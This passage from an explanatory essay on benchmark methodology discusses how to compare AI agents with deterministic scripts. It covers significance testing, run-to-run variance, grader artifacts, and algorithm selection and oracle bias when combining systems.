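Two of the other results need more caution. On 31 simple office tasks from a benchmark called WorkArena, ABCAgent scored 62.4% and the ordinary agent 84.9%. A sign test gave p = 0.041, and because Qi and colleagues count only p < 0.01 as significant, they describe the two systems as statistically indistinguishable. The 22.5-point gap is better read as a probable loss for ABCAgent that the benchmark was too small to confirm. Qi and colleagues warn elsewhere that non-significant results on their small benchmarks are not evidence of equality.

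On 5,000 school mathematics problems, ABCAgent scored 98.3% and the ordinary agent scored 97.3%. The researchers had lost the ordinary agent's results for individual problems, so they had to use an unpaired test, which gave p = 0.001. They call this test conservative because it can't benefit from pairing. But it also treats all 5,000 problems as independent when they come from only 100 templates, which makes it less conservative. For this reason, in a separate experiment on the same problems, the researchers ran the Wilcoxon test on the 100 templates instead of the individual problems.

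*System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) compares ordinary agents with System 1 agents, which never generate text. Fixed code turns each request into multiple-choice questions, such as which of 157 medical and biological tools to call, and a specially trained model picks the answers. Like a script, a System 1 agent gives the same result for the same request on the same hardware and software. The benchmark also includes a script that matches words and uses no model. This script called the right tool, or correctly declined, on 49.3% of 1,952 requests, but got only 10.9% fully correct. The best ordinary agent got 91.3% fully correct, and the best System 1 agent got 93.9%.

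Tzanis and Klontzas compared six System 1 agents with 18 settings of ordinary agents, which makes 108 pairs. With that many tests at the 5% level, about five would look significant even if all the systems were equally good. They therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/108, or about 0.0005, the next smallest to be below 0.05/107, and so on until one fails. The invented lead of 62 to 50, with its p of 0.043, would not have been significant after this correction.

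After the correction, System 1 agents were ahead in 73 pairs and ordinary agents in 11, with no significant difference in 24. All 11 losses involved the two weakest System 1 agents. The 73 wins are not independent, because every pair used the same requests and several of the models are closely related. Each ordinary agent attempted each request only once, so the tests don't show how many of its errors it would repeat.

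An agent can fill in some of a request's values correctly and others incorrectly, so the researchers compared the values with a sign-flip test. The test calculates how often the total difference in correct values would be as large as the one observed if the difference on each request were equally likely to favour either system. The result was closer on this measure, with 46 pairs favouring the System 1 agents, 19 favouring the ordinary agents and 43 undecided.

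### What the script's wins measure

A deterministic script either always passes a given task or always fails it, so none of its wins come from luck on its side. In the invented benchmark, the script can do 50 of the 100 tasks. Its nine wins are the tasks in that group that the agent failed, so the agent's failure rate on tasks the script can do is 18%. The agent's 21 wins all come from the other 50 tasks, where its pass rate is 42%.

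The lead follows from these two rates and the mix of tasks:

agent's lead = (share the script can't do × agent's pass rate there) − (share the script can do × agent's failure rate there)

= 0.5 × 0.42 − 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.12

The two rates describe the agent, but the shares depend on which tasks the benchmark's authors chose. A company's own work may contain a different mix. With the rates held fixed, the scores change as follows:

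| Share of tasks the script can do | Script | Agent | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 54 | 24 |
| 50% | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| 70% | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 90% | 90 | 78 | −12 |

The script and the agent have the same average score when the share of routine tasks is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18), or 70%. Above that share, the script wins on average, although neither system has changed. Many benchmarks leave out easy tasks, and FDE-Bench removes any task that one of its trivial submissions solves. Routine work is therefore probably more common in many workplaces than in the benchmarks meant to represent them.

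The 70% threshold is only as reliable as the two rates used to calculate it. With nine failures in 50 tasks, the agent's true failure rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The threshold would be 81% if that rate were 10%, and 58% if it were 30%. The rates may also change with the mix of tasks, for instance if a company's routine tasks are simpler than the benchmark's. A buyer could check this by running both systems on a sample of the company's own tasks.

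Changing the mix of tasks can't always reverse a result. On MetroLLM-Bench, for example, the leading models beat the script in every category that Hendriks compares, so a different mix of those categories could shrink their lead but not erase it.

If the script uses tools with random outputs, as a protein pipeline does, its wins are also partly luck. The same calculation then requires running the script several times to estimate how often it passes each task.

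### Failures that come and go

The 18% failure rate could arise because the agent always fails the same nine of the 50 tasks, or because it has an 18% chance of failing each one. In the second case, the agent would fail only one or two of the same nine tasks on a new run, along with about seven others. It therefore makes sense to run the agent again before trying to explain the nine failures.

The researcher should repeat all 100 tasks. If the agent got a second attempt only at the tasks it had lost to the script, its score could only rise.

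Agents' results vary a great deal between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, with several combinations of model, scaffold and settings. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choices, did not stop the variation. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them every time. When Qi and colleagues changed only the order of related tasks, the outcome changed for 19.4% of the tasks in one set.

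After five runs, the agent's result on a task is a share such as 3/5, so the researcher should use the bootstrap or the Wilcoxon test instead of McNemar's. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that with one run of each system on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a paired test can typically detect a difference of about 8 points. With enough runs to average out most of the randomness in the answers, it can detect a difference of 2 to 4 points.

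Averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions; one gets a random 50 right and the other a random 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, another 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking.

### Unfinished and invalid output

In some of the nine failures, the agent may have run out of steps or submitted a form with a missing field rather than given a wrong answer. To find out, researchers should report the share of tasks on which each system submits a valid answer, then compare answer quality on the tasks where both did. Comparing each system's average over its own finished tasks would be misleading, since an agent may finish mainly the easy ones.

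If the agent left four of the nine tasks unfinished, then it gave a wrong answer on only five tasks that the script can do. A higher step limit might recover the four unfinished tasks but would probably not help with the other five.

Completion also varies between runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested many agent configurations on four tasks. In 42% of configuration-task pairs, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Even among genuine attempts, 53.9% of the variation in scores came from repeating the same configuration, and the rest came from differences between configurations.

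Programs can fail in this way too. ABCAgent failed 35 of its attempts on the WorkArena office tasks. In 22 of these, the browser ended on a different page from the one the grader reads. Fourteen were orders that never reached the confirmation page. Qi and colleagues suspect that the programs didn't check which page they had left open. A program repeats a mistake like this every time it runs, so one omitted step can cause many failures, and adding that step can fix many of them.

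### Advantages that belong to the script or the grader

The script may be winning because it earns partial credit for standard files, as FDE-Bench's generic stub did, or because a task rewards leaving the starting state unchanged. The researcher can check this by grading a do-nothing submission and a generic template on the nine tasks. If either one passes a task, that task is faulty and its results are weak evidence about the agent.

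If the script had information that the agent lacked, the researcher should give the agent the same information and run it again. Qi and colleagues ran a similar test to see whether ABCAgent was better only because it had seen records of earlier conversations. On the telecom tasks, the ordinary agent succeeded in 60.3% of attempts without the records and 67.1% with them. ABCAgent, which had written its program from the same records, reached 78.9%. The information accounts for about 7 points of the 18.6-point gap. The program may not explain all of the rest, because the two systems ran on different scaffolds.

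A programmer may also have tuned the script to the test tasks, deliberately or not. Running the unchanged script on new tasks of the same kind would test for this. In the extreme case, each of the script's nine wins depends on a special rule for one test task. Its score would then fall from 50 to about 41 on the new tasks, and it would not beat the agent on any of them.

Tzanis and Klontzas took unusual care to avoid fitting their fixed code to the test. They improved the code only on a separate set of development requests and accepted only general rules, such as how to convert units, rather than rules for a particular tool. Before the test, they recorded a digital fingerprint of the code and settings so that any later change would be detectable. The test also included 123 prompts from published research, on which the System 1 agents did at least as well as the ordinary agents on average.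 These prompts are helpful but don't provide an independent check, because they come from two earlier agent systems by the same authors.

### Routine tasks and categories chosen afterwards

Once these causes are ruled out, the most likely explanation for the remaining script wins is that the tasks are routine. A fixed sequence of steps is enough for them, and an agent has more opportunities to make mistakes, such as adding a setting that nobody asked for. In the tests by Tzanis and Klontzas, between 5.5% and 19.7% of the ordinary agents' tool calls contained at least one invented value, depending on the model and settings.

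To test this explanation, someone who hasn't seen the results should label each task as routine or not, using a written rule. The rule might count a task as routine if the request states every value the tool needs and no company policy forbids the action. If the script's wins are concentrated in the routine group, that supports the explanation.

Looking at the nine tasks first and then finding something they have in common is much less convincing. Suppose the benchmark has ten categories with three discordant tasks in each, and the script has a 30% chance of winning each task. On average, the script will win at least two of the three tasks in about two categories, and there is a 91% chance that it will do so in at least one. An analyst could then explain why scripts are good at, say, invoices, even though the category makes no difference.

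*System 1 agents* contains a more realistic case. Among its 18 groups of tools, ordinary agents were better at filling in values for databases of clinical trials and chemical compounds. Tzanis and Klontzas describe these databases as heavy in identifiers, such as trial numbers, which could plausibly explain the result. Ordinary agents also averaged about four points more on the 239 requests that contain identifiers. But only 41 requests involved clinical trials and 32 involved chemistry, and these probably overlap with the 239. A new set of requests, half of them with identifiers, would show whether the pattern is real.

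### Using the script and the agent together

In the invented benchmark, the script and the agent between them solve 71 tasks, nine more than the agent solves alone. A company can benefit from those nine extra tasks only if it can tell which system's answer to use.

The easiest way is to check the result:

1. Run the script, which costs almost nothing.
2. Check whether its answer is right.
3. If it isn't, run the agent.

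With a perfect check, this combination solves all 71 tasks and needs the agent for only 50 of them, so it is better and cheaper than the agent alone. Not all work allows such a check. A wrong refund, for instance, may go unnoticed until later, and the script may have changed something the agent can't undo.

An imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose it accepts all of the script's correct answers but also 20% of the wrong ones. The agent then does not attempt ten of the 50 tasks that the script fails, and it would have solved 42% of those, or about four. The combination therefore solves about 67 tasks instead of 71. It still beats the agent alone as long as the check accepts less than 9/21, or 43%, of the script's wrong answers.

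Where no check is possible, the company has to predict which system will succeed. A simple rule might send requests for a standard fare to the script and everything else to the agent. If the rule sends the script six of the nine tasks that only the script solves, but also four of the 21 that only the agent solves, the combination solves 62 + 6 − 4 = 64 tasks.

Such a rule should identify the tasks that the script can do, rather than the tasks that the agent failed in one run, because the agent may fail different tasks in the next. If the agent has an 18% chance of failing each of the 50 tasks that the script can do, sending only the nine observed failures to the script would result in about 64 solved tasks on average in a new run. Sending all 50 to the script would result in 71.

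### Algorithm selection

Computer scientists have studied this choice since 1976, when John Rice described the algorithm selection problem. Given a set of problems, several algorithms and a measure of performance, the aim is to build a selector that picks an algorithm for each problem to maximize overall performance (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018, *Automated Algorithm Selection*).

Two reference points help to judge a selector. The single best solver is the one algorithm with the best average, which in the invented benchmark is the agent, at 62. The per-task best solver, usually called the virtual best solver, is an imaginary selector that always picks the better algorithm, here at 71. The gap between them is the most that selection could gain. A selector's result is then

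share of the gap closed = (selector − single best) / (per-task best − single best)

This measure is the normalised score with a different floor and ceiling. The rule that solves 64 tasks closes 2/9 (22%) of the gap. Kerschke and colleagues report that the best selectors for combinatorial problems, such as planning and scheduling, have closed between 25% and 96% of the gap.

SATzilla, one of the best-known selectors, works on satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. It chooses a solver using features of the formula that are quick to compute. Before measuring those features, it briefly runs a few solvers to solve the easy formulas, so that it doesn't waste time measuring them. A company that tries a script first and calls an agent only for the remaining tasks uses much the same idea.

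A selector needs algorithms with different strengths, and it needs features that show which algorithm is better for a given task. If the script had solved only tasks that the agent also solved, the gap would have been zero and no selector could have raised the score. A selector could still have saved money by sending easy tasks to the script.

### Why unions of noisy runs look too good

A union of several agents can show a gain even when none of them is better than the others at any task. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown illustrate this in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* with several copies of one randomised solver. Choosing between identical copies can't help, but if a researcher runs each copy once and keeps the best result for every problem, the set seems better than any single copy. The same happens when one agent makes several attempts. One agent that Bjarnason and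 colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run and 52.9% at least once in five runs. Presenting those runs as five different agents would show a gain of 18.5 percentage points from combining them.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two quantities. If system m passes a given task with probability pₘ, and the runs are independent, then

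per-task best choice = the largest pₘ

union = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

A selector has to choose one system before any answers are available, so its chance of success on a task can't exceed that of the best system for that task. The union is calculated after all the answers are in, and it counts a task as solved if any system solved it. If ten models each have a 10% chance of solving a task, independently of one another, a selector succeeds 10% of the time whichever model it chooses, but at least one of the ten succeeds about 65% of the time.

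The two quantities are equal for one agent and one deterministic script. Both are 1 if the script can do the task, and both are the agent's own chance of success if it can't. The 71 in the invented benchmark is therefore a fair estimate of what a perfect selector would score, although another set of tasks would give a somewhat different number. The two quantities are not equal for the union of FDE-Bench's seven models, which scores 92.6%. Some of its lead over the best single model probably comes from having seven attempts at each task.

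Chance differences between runs affect per-task best results by varying amounts. Cameron and colleagues ran 21 randomised solvers 50 times each on a sample of satisfiability problems. When they chose the solver with the best average on each problem, instead of the one with the luckiest single run, the gap between the best solver overall and the best solver for each problem shrank by about 15%. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) reports that the share of problems solved by at least one of two models ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% on the same problems, depending only on which recorded answer from each model was counted.

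Large claims about combining models need the same care. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that choosing the best model for each prompt could cut errors by 54% compared with the top single model on each benchmark, at the same cost. The figure rises to 82% if the selector can also choose among several finished answers. The 54% reduction requires perfectly predicting which model is best for each prompt, and the further gain requires a perfect check of the finished answers.

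Repeated runs reduce the bias but don't quite remove it, because the system with the best average on a task may still have been lucky. A further safeguard is to choose the best system for each task using half of the runs and score it on the other half. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used a similar split when choosing how many answers to collect from a model before taking a majority vote. Using the same answers for both choosing and scoring made the best possible result look 2.2 points higher for one model and 2.6 points higher for another than using separate halves.
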